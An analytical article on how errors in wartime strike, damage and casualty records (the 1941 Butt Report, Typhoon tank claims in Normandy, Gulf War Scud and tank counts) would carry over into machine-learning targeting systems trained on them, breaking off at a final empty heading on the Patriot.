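# Label errors in combat data and what they do to trained targeting systems

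## Where the labels in combat data come from

Armed forces record what they attacked, who or what they took the target to be, and what happened to it. Commanders use these records to plan the next attack. Engineers now also use them for machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a program learns a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. A program that spots vehicles in drone video, sorts people into fighters and civilians, or ranks targets for a commander needs many past cases with the answer attached. Engineers call the recorded answer the label, such as "tank", "militant" or "destroyed". The ground truth is what the target actually was or what actually happened to it.

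A label on a photograph of a road sign is easy to check because anyone can look at the picture again. In war, the person who writes the label is often far from the target and short of time, and nobody may ever inspect the wreck. For a few wars, investigators later compared the records with better evidence, such as a ground survey. This evidence, called a reference standard, has errors of its own, but the comparison gives some idea of how inaccurate the labels were.

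### One strike, from sensor to dataset

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a drone's infrared camera picks up a vehicle beside a farm building at night. The image records heat and shape but not colour, so any detail that only colour would reveal is already missing.

An analyst has to decide what the vehicle is. *FM 3-60* (2023), the U.S. Army's targeting manual, calls this step positive identification, which means confirming that the thing a sensor found is one of the targets the commander most wants. If the identification is too uncertain, the staff must point another sensor at the target. The analyst's answer then goes into a target report. The Army's list of eleven minimum entries for that report includes the likely error in the target's location but not the analyst's doubt about what the target is.

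A commander approves the strike and a missile hits something. The drone's crew reports a flash and a burning vehicle. Analysts elsewhere then judge what the strike did to its target, a process the military calls battle damage assessment (BDA). They may have a satellite image, a second drone video or an intercepted radio call, or they may have only the crew's report.

Even the crew's report can get lost or delayed. *Battle Damage Assessment* (Diehl and Sloan, 2005) described what a Pentagon test programme had found since 2000. In Afghanistan and Iraq, different services and headquarters wrote their mission reports in different formats. In a 2002 exercise in Korea, two versions of one message standard caused a 24-hour backlog. The programme also found damage assessments spread over several unlinked systems. For American forces in Korea, it built a single web database in which users could look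 up a target's number and name, whether a weapon had hit it, the damage and any recommendation to strike again. This suits a commander deciding whether to send another aircraft, but it reduces the evidence from a mission to a few fields.

Intelligence about the target itself is kept in larger databases. *JP 3-60* (2018), the Joint Chiefs of Staff's targeting doctrine, describes the Modernized Integrated Database, the Defense Department's authoritative repository of target intelligence, as a group of databases that replicate continuously between hundreds of nodes around the world. Software assembles an electronic folder on each target from entries in such databases and from image stores. Replication keeps everyone on the same data, but it also spreads wrong entries as widely as correct ones.

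To turn the strike into a training example, a developer would use the target's number to match the drone image to the database fields. This would pair the picture of the farm with the word "tank", or a picture from the next morning with the word "destroyed", without any record of the analyst's hesitation.

Many cases never receive a label. The Army lets a unit choose not to assess a target, which leaves the target's status unknown, and a vehicle that nobody struck has no strike result to record. Statisticians use the term "selective labels" for data in which outcomes are known only for the cases someone chose to act on. A training set made of strikes has no example of a tractor that an analyst studied and correctly left alone, unless someone deliberately kept the record.

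### Physical and functional damage

American joint doctrine divides BDA into three successive phases. Physical damage assessment estimates the damage that blast, fragments and fire did to the target. Functional damage assessment estimates whether the target can still do its job, and how long the enemy would need to replace that function. Target system assessment adds up the effect of all attacks on a whole system, such as the enemy's air defences.

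The Army bases the physical estimate on "observed or interpreted damage" but describes the functional estimate as "inferred". Physical damage leaves marks that a camera can pick up, such as a crater or a burnt hull. Whether a target still works shows only when somebody tries to use it. A radar that has stopped transmitting may be a wreck, or its crew may have switched it off to avoid the next missile. A tank with a small hole in its armour can look intact from above even though its crew is dead, and a factory with a collapsed roof can still have working machines. To settle such cases, an analyst needs other kinds of evidence gathered over days, such as transmissions, movement and the arrival of repair crews.

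Analysts do not always seek evidence beyond imagery. Diehl and Sloan reported that analysts in a 2002 exercise relied almost exclusively on imagery, although the simulation could generate reports from more than 50 other collection assets. A "destroyed" label may therefore be based only on visible damage, while the commander takes it to mean that the target no longer works.

The Army grades a battle damage assessment anywhere from highly reliable down to "best guess", depending on the quantity and quality of the collection assets behind it, and asks intelligence officers to verify another headquarters' assessment "if time permits". The drones and satellites used to assess damage are also needed to find new targets. Diehl and Sloan described constant competition between the two jobs, and a trend among commanders to accept predicted damage for precision weapons, from computer models for example,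 rather than wait for a formal report. A prediction is a reasonable basis for a quick decision, but a program trained on it as a label would reproduce the weapon model's expectations and could never learn where the weapon fails.

These findings are two decades old and sensors have improved a great deal since, but the formal method is still in force. The Joint Targeting School's five-day *Combat Assessment (CA) Course* (2026) teaches officers the procedures in a standing instruction from the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs.

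### Who writes the labels

A strike can produce three kinds of label. An identity label records who or what the target was. A damage label records what the strike did to it. An outcome label records who else was harmed.

Intelligence analysts assign the identity label first, because it is needed before anyone fires. Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College study of AI in command systems, notes that when a classifier identifies a tank, operators can check the sensor data, which he calls straightforward in concept but difficult in practice. Membership of an armed group is not visible in an image in the same way. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive piece by Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, follows a fictional strike in which software scores a man seven out of ten, the cut-off, for the likelihood that he belongs to the opposing army. The analyst has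 three minutes to review posts in a language he or she does not read, skips part of the evidence and confirms the score. Such records pose a real difficulty, because if a confirmation like this later became a training label, the next version of the software would be learning from the last version's output, recorded as a human judgment.

The analyst's label also justifies the attack, so changing it afterwards means admitting a mistake. Even a correct label can go out of date. The Joint Chiefs explain that, under the law of war, a school becomes a military objective if enemy forces take up position in it and attacking it would offer a definite military advantage, and it may stop being one when they leave.

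The crew makes the first damage label within minutes, from a cockpit or a video feed. The crew has a stake in the answer, because a kill counts as success and a miss may mean going back. Even honest crews can overclaim, or report more enemy losses than occurred, because a flash in the dark looks much the same whether the missile hit the tank or the ground beside it. Analysts in the assessment cell have less at stake personally, but they judge the strike hours or days later, often with less evidence. Diehl and Sloan found that untrained or unqualified temporary staff had been a problem in these cells throughout the campaigns in Afghanistan and Iraq, as in earlier wars.

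The outcome label is usually recorded last, if at all. The Army's definition of battle damage assessment (BDA) covers enemy units, weapons and personnel but not civilians, so finding out whether any civilians died takes a separate effort. The evidence is often held by relatives, hospitals and journalists whom the attacking force cannot easily reach. That force also has the most to lose from the answer. The Army warns its own targeting staffs that harm to civilians can amount to a violation of the law of war and expose the military to "global criticism". When nobody investigates, the entry for civilian deaths tends to be zero, which is hard to distinguish in a database from a zero that somebody checked.

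### How a program learns from labels

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, such as "destroyed" and "not destroyed". *The Battle with Data* (Whitty, 2022), a Marine Corps officer's introduction to the subject, describes supervised training, the usual way to build one. The program receives an example, such as an image stored as a grid of numbers, and produces an answer. The training procedure compares that answer with the example's label and slightly adjusts the program's internal settings to reduce the difference. It repeats this over many examples. If all goes well, the program then gives good answers for images outside the training set.

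Whitty uses the standard term "ground-truth labels" for the correct answers, but the training procedure uses whatever labels people entered, without checking whether they are correct. Just Security's *The Machine Got it Wrong?* gives an example. If enough of the training examples labeled "incoming threat" are objects flying faster than 300 knots in a particular direction, the system will probably give similar objects that label later. Airliners also fly faster than 300 knots, so the system could mislabel them because of a rule that no programmer wrote and no officer approved.

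A label with two possible values can be wrong in two ways. As an invented example, suppose an air force makes 1,000 strikes on vehicles and 400 of them destroy the target.

| | Recorded as destroyed | Recorded as not destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| **Truly destroyed (400)** | 360 correct | 40 false negatives |
| **Truly not destroyed (600)** | 120 false positives | 480 correct |

The false-positive label rate is the share of truly negative cases that somebody recorded as positive, here 120 out of 600, or 20 percent. The false-negative label rate is the share of truly positive cases that somebody recorded as negative, here 40 out of 400, or 10 percent.

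Arguments about military claims usually cite a different figure, the share of claimed kills that were false. Here it is 120 out of 480, or 25 percent, and it depends on how many strikes succeeded as well as on how careful the record-keepers were. Comparing totals hides even more, because misses recorded as kills offset kills recorded as misses. The air force in the table claims 480 kills against a true 400, an excess of 80, yet 160 of its records are wrong. Had it recorded only 40 misses as kills, its total would be exactly right and 80 records would still be wrong. That total might be good enough for a historian counting tanks, but not for a developer training on the individual records.

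### Random noise and systematic error

Random label noise consists of errors unrelated to the features of the case, as when a clerk occasionally ticks the wrong box. Systematic label errors mostly go in one direction or depend on features of the case, such as darkness, distance or neighbourhood. If crews mistake misses for kills mainly at night, for example, the errors will be concentrated in the night-time images.

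Random and systematic labelling errors affect a classifier differently because it learns patterns. Random mistakes have no pattern, so correct labels tend to outweigh them given enough examples, though this takes more data and doesn't always work, depending on the numbers involved. A systematic mistake is a pattern, so the classifier learns it as readily as it learns the truth, and more data with the same mistake only reinforces it. Just Security mentions roadwork teams in some countries who dig at night because it is cooler. If analysts had labelled night-time diggers as insurgents planting bombs, a program trained on their records would consistently flag the road crews.

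Discussions of military AI usually treat systematic label error as a kind of bias. *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2024), a paper for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, distinguishes a neutral sense of bias, in which a system is skewed towards some environment or characteristic, from a sense in which the skew treats groups of people unfairly. Many of its examples concern which cases are in the data. A system might, for instance, take Western architectural styles, such as those of churches, to be typical of all protected civilian buildings. Systematic label error is a narrower problem, and it can occur even when a dataset includes all the right buildings. The two problems may well occur together, since an analyst who has never seen a certain kind of shrine is likely to mislabel one.

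In any set of combat records, both the size and the direction of the errors matter. Opposite types of error can favor the same side. An inflated count of destroyed tanks contains false positives and a missing civilian death is a false negative, but both make the force that keeps the record look better.

### What is public and what is secret

It is only partly known how far armed forces train their systems on records like these, but their use of machine learning in targeting is public knowledge. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017, first applying machine learning to drone video, and Ukraine has opened footage from the front to developers who train models on it. Whitty cites a US Air Force statement that it had used AI to support targeting. Pfaff, drawing on a 2024 Georgetown University report, writes that AI tools let the fire-support staff of the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps do with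 20 people what had taken significantly more during the Iraq War. He also wants command systems to improve through feedback over time, which would regularly feed battlefield results back into the software.

Armed forces have a strong incentive to use data from the war itself, and strike archives are an obvious place to start. Whitty points out that labelled images of birds and stop signs exist in the thousands or millions, while labelled data from military sensors is often scarce, so a force has to set up its own system for gathering and labelling it.

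A developer can use an archive's images without its labels by paying people to mark the vehicles again, frame by frame. Errors in the strike reports then don't affect the new labels. This works for "truck" and "tank". It works much less well for "militant", which annotators can't determine from an image, or for "destroyed" when it means that a vehicle no longer works, and it can't identify a civilian death that happened under a roof. For those labels, the developer depends on someone's record.

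Outsiders do not know which choice the developers of the main systems made, whether a "possible" kill enters a dataset as a kill, or what share of the labels anyone checked against a reference standard. No published experiment appears to have trained a targeting model on real combat labels and measured the harm caused by their errors. Errors in the records are documented, at least for the wars where someone later checked, but their effect on the models has to be inferred from statistics and from experiments on other kinds of data.

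## British bombing and tank claims, 1941–1944

For the first two years of the Second World War, the Royal Air Force (RAF) relied almost entirely on its crews' reports to learn what its bombers had hit. It had lost as many as half the aircraft it sent on daylight raids, so it switched to bombing at night, when crews struggled to navigate and sometimes strayed over neutral countries. Their reports were still encouraging, according to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*. These reports were more basic than damage labels because they recorded only whether an aircraft had attacked its target.

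### The photographs of summer 1941

The Air Ministry wanted a way to check crews' reports, so the RAF began fitting bombers with cameras that took a picture when the bombs dropped. It had 75 cameras in March 1941 and 200 by September. Pilots disliked having to fly level over the target while the camera worked, and smoke, flares, gun flashes and searchlights spoiled many of the pictures. From June, however, the RAF's photographic interpreters received enough usable pictures for someone to compare them with the reports.

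Frederick Lindemann, Winston Churchill's friend and scientific adviser, proposed the comparison, and Charles Portal, the head of the RAF, agreed to it. Lindemann gave the job to David Bensusan-Butt, a young economist on his staff. Butt took about 650 photographs from 100 raids between 2 June and 25 July 1941 and compared the place in each photograph with the target the crew claimed to have attacked. He counted an aircraft as successful if it had come within five miles, which is generous, since a circle of that radius covers nearly 80 square miles. His report of 18 August, now known as the Butt Report, gave these fractions for aircraft recorded as attacking their target:

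| Raids | Came within five miles | Did not (share of recorded attacks) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1 in 3 | 67% |
| French ports | 2 in 3 | 33% |
| Germany as a whole | 1 in 4 | 75% |
| The Ruhr, Germany's main industrial area | 1 in 10 | 90% |
| Full moon | 2 in 5 | 60% |
| New moon | 1 in 15 | 93% |

Haze and anti-aircraft fire also made the results much worse. The fractions leave out the many aircraft that never attacked. Only about one in five of all the bombers sent out came within five miles of the target.

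The right-hand column gives the share of claims that were false, not the false-positive label rate. To work out that rate, Butt would also have needed to count the crews who failed to reach the target and said so.

The RAF could find every condition in the table, such as the target and the phase of the moon, in its own files or an almanac. Planners could therefore have used these records to tell fairly reliable claims from nearly worthless ones. A flat discount, like the one German army intelligence applied to its own side's tank claims, would have wasted that information. If a planner had counted a third of all claims as successes, which was right on average, he would have credited 33 successes to every 100 claimed attacks on both the Ruhr and the French ports, when there were about 10 on the Ruhr and 67 on the ports. He might have had the right total and still sent crews to the wrong places.

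Butt's fractions are enough to show that the error was systematic. A program trained on the crews' claims to predict which raids would succeed would have had too few recorded failures to learn from in the conditions where failure was most common. Butt broke the results down by only one condition at a time, so his fractions don't show what happened over the Ruhr under a new moon, or how much of the better result over French ports came from the coastline, which is easy to recognise even in poor light.

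Senior RAF officers replied that the statistics were faulty. In September, the RAF's planning staff used the damage German bombs had done to British cities to calculate that 4,000 bombers could destroy 43 German towns. This did not address Butt's comparison, since it concerned what bombs do once they land on a town. A better objection would have been that his photographs came only from the minority of aircraft with cameras, whose crews may have been better or worse than the rest. But later evidence supported his findings. Postwar studies found that 49 percent of the bombs Bomber Command dropped between May 1940 and May 1941 fell in open country. People who lived through the 1941 raids on Cologne estimated that three to five aircraft had come on nights when the RAF had sent 80 or more.

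Decisions made in the meantime relied on the uncorrected record. On 9 July 1941, during the period Butt examined, Bomber Command received orders to attack the German transport system and civilian morale. According to *Toward the Offensive*, a chapter of the RAF's official history, the full extent of the crews' failure to find their targets was only just becoming clear at the time. After the Butt Report, the RAF worked on navigation but also switched its targets to whole cities, which were easier to hit.

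Photographs could show where an aircraft had been but not what its bombs had done. According to Canada's official history of the air war, only five of the 468 photographs that analysts plotted from a later raid on Berlin were taken within three miles of the aiming point. The raid still caused considerable destruction, including at thirteen industrial works.

### Eighty-four burning tanks at Mortain

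The second case concerns damage labels. Early on 7 August 1944, two months after the Normandy landings, German armoured divisions attacked through mist near Mortain, hoping to reach the sea and cut off the American forces to the south. The mist cleared around noon, and British Typhoons, fighter-bombers that each carried eight unguided rockets, found 50 to 60 tanks and about 200 other vehicles crowded onto a narrow road. Squadrons took turns attacking until evening. The RAF flew 294 Typhoon sorties against the Mortain area that day and lost three aircraft.

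The aviation historian Alfred Price, in *The rocket-firing Typhoons in Normandy*, gives the pilots' claims as 84 tanks destroyed, 35 probably destroyed and 21 damaged. The RAF's official account, reproduced in the blog post *Typhoons in the Battle of Mortain, August 1944* (2019), lists the same numbers under the headings "flamers", "smokers" and "damaged". The pilots had seen fire or smoke, and the RAF took a fire to mean that the tank was destroyed.

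Sources differ on the totals. A historian quoted in the forum thread *Best Tank Killer of WW2 continued* cites the Typhoons' commander, who reported 89 tanks destroyed, 56 other tracked vehicles probably destroyed and 56 tanks damaged. American pilots claimed additional tanks, bringing the two air forces' combined claims to 153 destroyed.

The Germans withdrew on 12 August. Over the next eight days, scientists from the British army and a separate party from the RAF searched the battlefield. The army scientists' work is in the Operational Research Group's *Operational Research in Northwest Europe* (1946), a collection of their wartime reports. They recorded the size and position of the holes in each wreck, whether the tank had burnt, and whether there were rocket or bomb craters nearby. They found 43 German tanks. American ground weapons had destroyed 19, rockets 7 and bombs 2. German crews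 had blown up or abandoned another 11, and the scientists couldn't tell what had happened to the remaining 4.

Nine tanks out of 84 claims is about 11 percent. That figure is generous to the Typhoon pilots, since the searchers couldn't separate British victims from American ones and the nine may include some of each. The answer also depends on what one accepts as support for a claim:

| Tanks counted in the pilots' favour | Number | Share of 84 RAF claims | Share of all 153 claims |
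|---|---|---|---|
| Hit by a rocket or bomb | 9 | 11% | 6% |
| Also those with an unknown cause | 13 | 15% | 8% |
| Also those the crews abandoned or blew up | 24 | 29% | 16% |
| Every tank found, including those ground troops hit | 43 | 51% | 28% |

Even the last row, which is far too lenient, supports only half of the RAF's claims. The abandoned tanks are hard to count as confirmed kills. The Operational Research Group pointed out that pilots generally backed up a claim by mentioning flames, smoke or an explosion, and a tank in working order shows none of these.

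The rocket's accuracy provides an independent check on the claims. Price uses a wartime report on operations in April and May 1944 to estimate that a salvo of eight rockets had about a 0.7 percent chance of hitting a tank. The Typhoons fired 2,088 rockets on 7 August, enough for 261 salvos. At that rate, they would have scored about two hits if the pilots had aimed every salvo at a tank. Targets packed nose to tail and pilots firing from close range could well have raised this to seven. For 84 kills, nearly one salvo in three would have had to hit.

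### What the search could have missed

According to the blog post, the army scientists were too sure of their conclusions. They arrived five days after the air attack, and by then the two armies had fought over the same ground with artillery and anti-tank guns, so a shell might have gone through a tank that a rocket had already stopped. Wrecks were also disappearing. On 13 August the RAF's investigators examined 25 vehicles on one road from 7:30 to 15:00, and by the time they finished, engineers had cleared the road. They later heard about three German salvage depots to the east, but almost all the vehicles had gone when they got there. Most of the army's map references lie in a small area north of Mortain, while pilots may have attacked columns well behind the front.

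The army scientists had considered salvage as an explanation and rejected it, arguing that a tank destroyed from the air was hardly ever worth recovering and that German repair units were already leaving this part of Normandy. They also pointed out that the pilots had claimed another 43 tanks as probably destroyed and 56 as damaged. A recovery team would have taken these up to 99 easier cases before any burnt-out hulls.

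That answers the question of salvage well, but not the question of the search area. For the search area, the scientists relied partly on a low flight over the battlefield, which they said confirmed the ground count. In the introduction to their collected reports, written after the war, they admitted that looking for knocked-out tanks from an aeroplane at Mortain had not been a great success.

The search would have had to miss 33 tanks that aircraft had destroyed, nearly four times the number it found, for half of the RAF's 84 claims to be supported. This seems unlikely. The RAF's own investigators, who had no reason to belittle the pilots, reached very similar conclusions from almost the same evidence. The finding that most of the claims were wrong is more reliable than the exact figure of 11 percent.

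### Wrong causes at Falaise

Within two weeks of Mortain, the German army in Normandy was retreating east through a narrowing gap near Falaise, under almost constant air and artillery attack. Claims reached the public before anyone had inspected the battlefield. On 21 August, the Dominion's *Disaster from the Air* (1944) carried a statement by the Canadian commander, Harry Crerar, who was defending the pilots after Allied aircraft had mistakenly hit Canadian vehicles. He listed 77 tanks on fire, 42 smoking and 55 damaged as the air force's "accomplishments", but said the figures were incomplete.

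The army scientists then followed the German retreat as far as the River Seine. They examined scattered vehicles one by one. On roads crowded with wreckage, they counted everything and inspected a sample. They also questioned French residents and prisoners.

Pilots' claims for lorries and cars were reasonably accurate. The two air forces claimed 6,251 vehicles of all kinds, and the Operational Research Group estimated very roughly that aircraft had destroyed a little over 3,000. It accepted the claims as a fair indication of the losses. Some of that agreement was luck, because the false claims were partly offset by about 700 vehicles that medium bomber crews had destroyed beside the Seine but never claimed.

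The claims for tanks were much worse. Typhoon pilots claimed 222 armoured vehicles, but of 301 tanks and self-propelled guns that the scientists examined closely, rockets had destroyed ten. Price gives a breakdown for a wider group of 385 armoured vehicles, which includes lightly armoured troop carriers and scout cars:

| Cause of loss | Vehicles | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Rockets | 14 | 4% |
| Bombs | 4 | 1% |
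| Machine guns or cannon fired from the air | 21 | 5% |
| Destroyed by their own crews | 148 | 38% |
| Abandoned undamaged | 121 | 31% |
| Other causes | 77 | 20% |

Air weapons account for 39 of the 385 (10 percent) and German crews for 269 (70 percent). Machine guns and cannon destroyed only lighter vehicles and no tanks.

At Mortain, pilots claimed more tanks than anybody could find. Around Falaise, the British and American air forces together claimed 391 armoured vehicles, fewer than the 667 that searchers found the Germans had left behind. The vehicles really were lost, but mostly not in the way the pilots reported. This might not matter much for a program that only has to recognise a wreck in a photograph, but a program that recommends weapons would learn from the same records that rockets are good at destroying tanks.

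Even after a careful inspection, the cause of a tank's loss depends partly on definition. Most of the tanks that crews left behind had run out of fuel, according to Price, and aircraft were good at destroying the lorries that carried it. Of 1,361 lorries and cars that the searchers examined, air weapons had hit 435, nearly all of them with machine guns or cannon. Traffic jams stranded other vehicles. In the western part of the retreat, the army scientists blamed the jams largely on air attack, so they counted abandoned vehicles as air casualties. An inspector could therefore reasonably record the same tank as "abandoned undamaged" or as a loss to air power.

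The Falaise search missed almost half the vehicles at the mouth of the pocket, mostly in narrow lanes, orchards and woods. After the report came out, an army clearance unit recounted nearly the same area and found 5,644 vehicles. The scientists had counted a little over 3,000 and raised that to an estimate of 3,379 to allow for vehicles they hadn't seen. They replied that almost all the missing vehicles were abandoned ones, so the effect was "quantitative rather than qualitative". If so, air weapons destroyed an even smaller share of the vehicles than they had reported. The recount is still a reason for caution about Mortain. If the searchers there missed the same share of the tanks that aircraft destroyed, the true number was about 17 instead of nine, or 20 percent of the RAF's claims.

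### Why the pilots were wrong

Pilots could have overclaimed without lying. A Typhoon pilot attacking a lightly defended target fired from roughly 1,000 yards and then had to pull out of the dive, so he rarely had a clear view of where his rockets landed. Pulling out also turned the camera away from the target, so there was no film of the strike to check afterwards. Smoke and dust soon covered the road at Mortain, and most of the fires were real even when the pilot hadn't caused them.

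The searchers' notes on one Panther tank show how a pilot could mistakenly claim a kill. The tank had burnt out and rockets had struck all along the road around it, so any pilot passing overhead would have had good reason to claim it. But the hole came from a bazooka, an infantry anti-tank rocket launcher, and led straight into the ammunition. The searchers thought the soldier might have fired at almost point-blank range after the crew had run away.

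Several pilots could also claim the same vehicle, because an arriving squadron could not know which tanks the previous one had hit. Near Falaise, local people told the scientists that aircraft had machine-gunned an armoured troop carrier twelve times while it stood in plain view, out of petrol. Marks on the vehicle and the road supported their account. The abandoned carrier might therefore have led to a dozen separate, honest claims.

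A troop carrier could have entered the records as a tank. The RAF's account of Mortain accepts that pilots were likely to call any armoured vehicle a tank. The army scientists thought pilots should easily tell a troop carrier from a tank and should stop claiming both as "armour". The air force disagreed, at least for enclosed country under combat conditions. Anyone building a dataset from these reports would have had to decide what "armour" meant, because the people who wrote the reports hadn't agreed on it.

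### Effects that leave no wreck

In comments that the Operational Research Group printed alongside the Falaise findings, the RAF conceded that its claims against armour were too high, if armour meant tanks and similar vehicles. Its main objection was that a survey of wrecks couldn't measure the fear that air attacks caused. It also argued that a lack of physical destruction was no reason to give up the rocket until something better was available.

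There is good evidence that German tank crews feared the rockets. Prisoners told the RAF that crews were terrified of them even though they knew a direct hit was unlikely. After an earlier attack on a retreating column, on 29 July, the army scientists found a Panther that its crew had abandoned on the road in perfect condition, with its petrol and ammunition. At Mortain, the German Seventh Army reported that its advance had been at a standstill since 13:00, about the time the first Typhoons attacked. American officers at the battle agreed that the aircraft had helped to save them. One of them, Lieutenant Colonel Bond, usually thought airmen's tank claims optimistic, but said he could believe about 100 for the whole day. He was evidently right that the aircraft had helped, but wrong about the number of tanks.

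The RAF's official history, *Liberation of North West Europe*, suggests that German accounts are probably the best evidence of what the aircraft achieved. But German officers blamed Typhoons for most of their tank losses at Mortain, although ground weapons had destroyed twice as many tanks as aircraft had. Price suggests that it suited them to blame their own air force for failing to protect them. The timing is also less conclusive than it looks, since the clearing mist gave American gunners a better view too.

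During the German offensive in the Ardennes, in December 1944 and January 1945, Allied pilots claimed 413 armoured vehicles. A joint army and air force team searched about 30 of the claim sites, covering 90 of the claimed vehicles, and examined 101 German armoured vehicles nearby. It credited aircraft with one for certain and possibly six more. Deep snow hid rocket craters and scorched ground, so the team may have missed some vehicles that aircraft had destroyed. In several places, bombs had fallen among tanks that ground troops had already destroyed.

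This time the two services agreed on how to interpret the count, concluding that the air forces had done a great deal to stop the offensive but had directly destroyed an insignificant number of tanks. Their important contribution was bombing and strafing supply routes, which kept essential supplies from the front. A record of kills omits tanks that never arrived because their petrol had burnt miles away, and tanks that stayed hidden under trees while Typhoons circled above.

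## Scud launchers and Patriot interceptions in the 1991 Gulf War

In January and February 1991, a US-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait with more than five weeks of air attacks, followed by a ground offensive of about 100 hours. The coalition could record its attacks far better than the Typhoon pilots of 1944 could. Some aircraft filmed their own bombs exploding, satellites photographed the battlefield, and the computers of the Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, logged a result for each missile. Investigators who checked the wartime claims still had to reduce them sharply.

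### The Scud hunt

Iraq fired 88 modified Scuds, Soviet-designed ballistic missiles with extra range, mostly at Israel and Saudi Arabia, from vehicles that could drive away within minutes. Aircrews reported destroying around 80 of these mobile launchers, and special forces claimed another nine to eleven. The main check on these claims is the *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), which the U.S. Air Force commissioned from an independent team under Eliot Cohen of Johns Hopkins University. The team could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed a single launcher, though it allowed that they might have hit a handful. United Nations inspectors also found no hard evidence that aircraft had destroyed any, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Three*.

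In any case, the coalition could not have destroyed as many launchers as claimed. The team thought Iraq had started the war with no more than thirty-odd mobile launchers, and at least 19 survived. Even if the coalition destroyed all the others, the total would be about 16, fewer than one in five of the claims. The comparison is slightly unfair to pilots of the A-10, a ground-attack aircraft, because some of the 51 launchers they claimed may have been real launchers for a smaller rocket.

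Most of the crews' claims of destroyed Scud launchers came from attacks on real objects in the launch areas, such as decoys and fuel lorries, that looked like launchers on radar or infrared. Crews had usually destroyed something, so the damage label "destroyed" was often right even though the identity label "Scud launcher" was wrong.

In late 1990, before the war, the Air Force sent several types of strike aircraft to look for a real Scud launcher at night with infrared sensors. Although the crews had precise coordinates, the launcher was "virtually impossible to find", especially when its missile was lying flat. During the war, Iraq fired more than 80 percent of its Scuds at night. Crews on patrol saw a launch on 42 occasions but could make out a target well enough to attack it on only eight of them.

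The sensors could not distinguish launchers from similar vehicles. On 30 January, Central Command, the American headquarters running the war, showed reporters a video from an F-15E and said that at least three and possibly seven of the vehicles in it were mobile launchers. The U.S. Air Force team concluded that they were far more likely commercial fuel lorries. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Mobile Short-Range Ballistic Missile Targeting in Operation DESERT STORM* (1991) drew a similar conclusion from imagery and a limited amount of gun-camera film. The agency's analysts also noted that Iraq could quickly move or hide a damaged launcher, so a real kill might have left no wreck.

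Iraq used decoy launchers. UN observers, who later oversaw the destruction of both launchers and decoys, reported that nobody could tell the best decoys from real launchers by eye at more than 25 yards, even on the ground. In the Los Angeles Times' *Foe Skilled at Trickery, Decoys Show*, an Italian manufacturer said that Iraq was probably using life-sized models his firm had built, though he would not say whether he had sold any to Iraq. The models were moulded fibreglass on metal frames, with enough metal to mislead radar.

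Decoys should be especially harmful to a classifier, because their makers copy the features that a sensor measures. A program trained on the crews' pictures and labels would probably learn to classify fuel lorries and fibreglass models as launchers. Relabelling the pictures would not help much, since an infrared image of a good decoy may contain nothing that distinguishes it from a real launcher. Yugoslav forces also used decoys against NATO aircraft in Kosovo in 1999.

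Iraq launched 33 Scuds in the first week and only 55 in the remaining 36 days, with the fewest in the third and fourth weeks. The Air Force team thought this lull had probably raised hopes that some of the claimed kills were real, but the launches then picked up again. The patrols may well have disrupted the Iraqi crews without destroying their launchers, much as the Typhoons had frightened German crews.

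### How many tanks before the ground attack?

Commanders needed to know when bombing had weakened the Iraqi army enough for a ground attack. By 23 February, the day before it began, their own headquarters and the intelligence agencies in Washington disagreed by a factor of up to three about the number of tanks destroyed:

| Estimate for 23 February | Tanks | Armoured personnel carriers | Artillery pieces |
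|---|---|---|---|
| Central Command | 1,688 (39%) | 929 (32%) | 1,452 (47%) |
| Defense Intelligence Agency | 685 (16%) | 373 (13%) | 622 (20%) |
| Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) | 524 (12%) | 245 (9%) | 255 (8%) |

Central Command combined figures from its Army and Marine headquarters. The Army used imagery, reports from A-10 pilots and cockpit video of laser-guided bombs, then discounted the claims. It counted each A-10 claim as a third of a kill and each claim by an F-111F, a bomber that dropped laser-guided bombs, as half. It ignored claims from aircraft that dropped unguided bombs. The Marines had no formal discount. The House Armed Services Committee later found that the Army had "no book, no doctrine" for this work (Roanoke Times, *Report Says Air Attack Successes Overstated*, 1993).

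The Washington agencies ignored pilots' reports and counted only the damage that national intelligence sources, such as satellites, clearly showed. Most Iraqi tanks sat in pits behind banks of earth, and imagery often showed no external damage to tanks that bombs had destroyed. The U.S. Air Force team therefore treated the Washington figures as a minimum. At the end of January, after two weeks of bombing, the CIA had counted no destroyed tanks in the Republican Guard, Iraq's best-equipped force.

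General Norman Schwarzkopf, the American commander, refused to have the percentages in his briefings. His staff instead coloured each division on a chart by its rough effectiveness, taking account of desertion and other things that were harder to count.

After the war, analysts compared Central Command's estimates with photographs of the Republican Guard's three heavy divisions. Central Command had credited air attacks with destroying 388 of the divisions' tanks, but the analysts counted 166, or 43 percent of the claim. It had underestimated the losses of armoured personnel carriers, claiming 142 where the analysts counted 203. Pilots had reported some carriers, self-propelled guns and lorries as tanks, a confusion that army scientists had complained about in Normandy. They had also attacked decoys and vehicles that were already destroyed.

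The Army's discount was a sensible allowance for bombs that missed, but it did not correct for confusion between tanks and troop carriers. Analysts found 239 places where laser-guided bombs had landed in these divisions' positions, and 106 of the bombs (44 percent) had destroyed or badly damaged a vehicle. That is close to the half credit the Army gave the F-111F.

The Air Force team judged that Central Command had overcounted destroyed tanks across the theatre by about 300. Central Command had also overestimated Iraq's initial number of tanks by about 800. The two errors nearly cancelled out, since the corrected figures of 1,388 destroyed out of 3,475 give 40 percent, almost exactly the share Central Command had reported.

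The estimate of 300 is hard to reconcile with the Republican Guard count. Those three divisions account for 222 of the surplus, which leaves only about 80 false kills among the other 1,300. If claims were equally inflated everywhere, aircraft would have destroyed about 720 tanks, or 21 percent of the real total, which is close to the Defense Intelligence Agency's number. The true number may be somewhere in between, since prisoners from several divisions said that air attacks had destroyed almost all their armour and artillery. Teams that visited the battlefield could not settle the question, because the largest found only 163 tanks and none reached the western front line.

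Central Command's final claim, which included the ground war, put Iraqi losses at 3,847 tanks. That was more than Iraq had brought to the theatre, and photographs from 1 March show that 842 got away. Defense.info's *The Fog of War Never Lifts* (2025) still gives an inflated loss of 3,700 out of 4,280 tanks, and accuses the wartime analysts of incompetence for doubting it.

### The Patriot's own verdict

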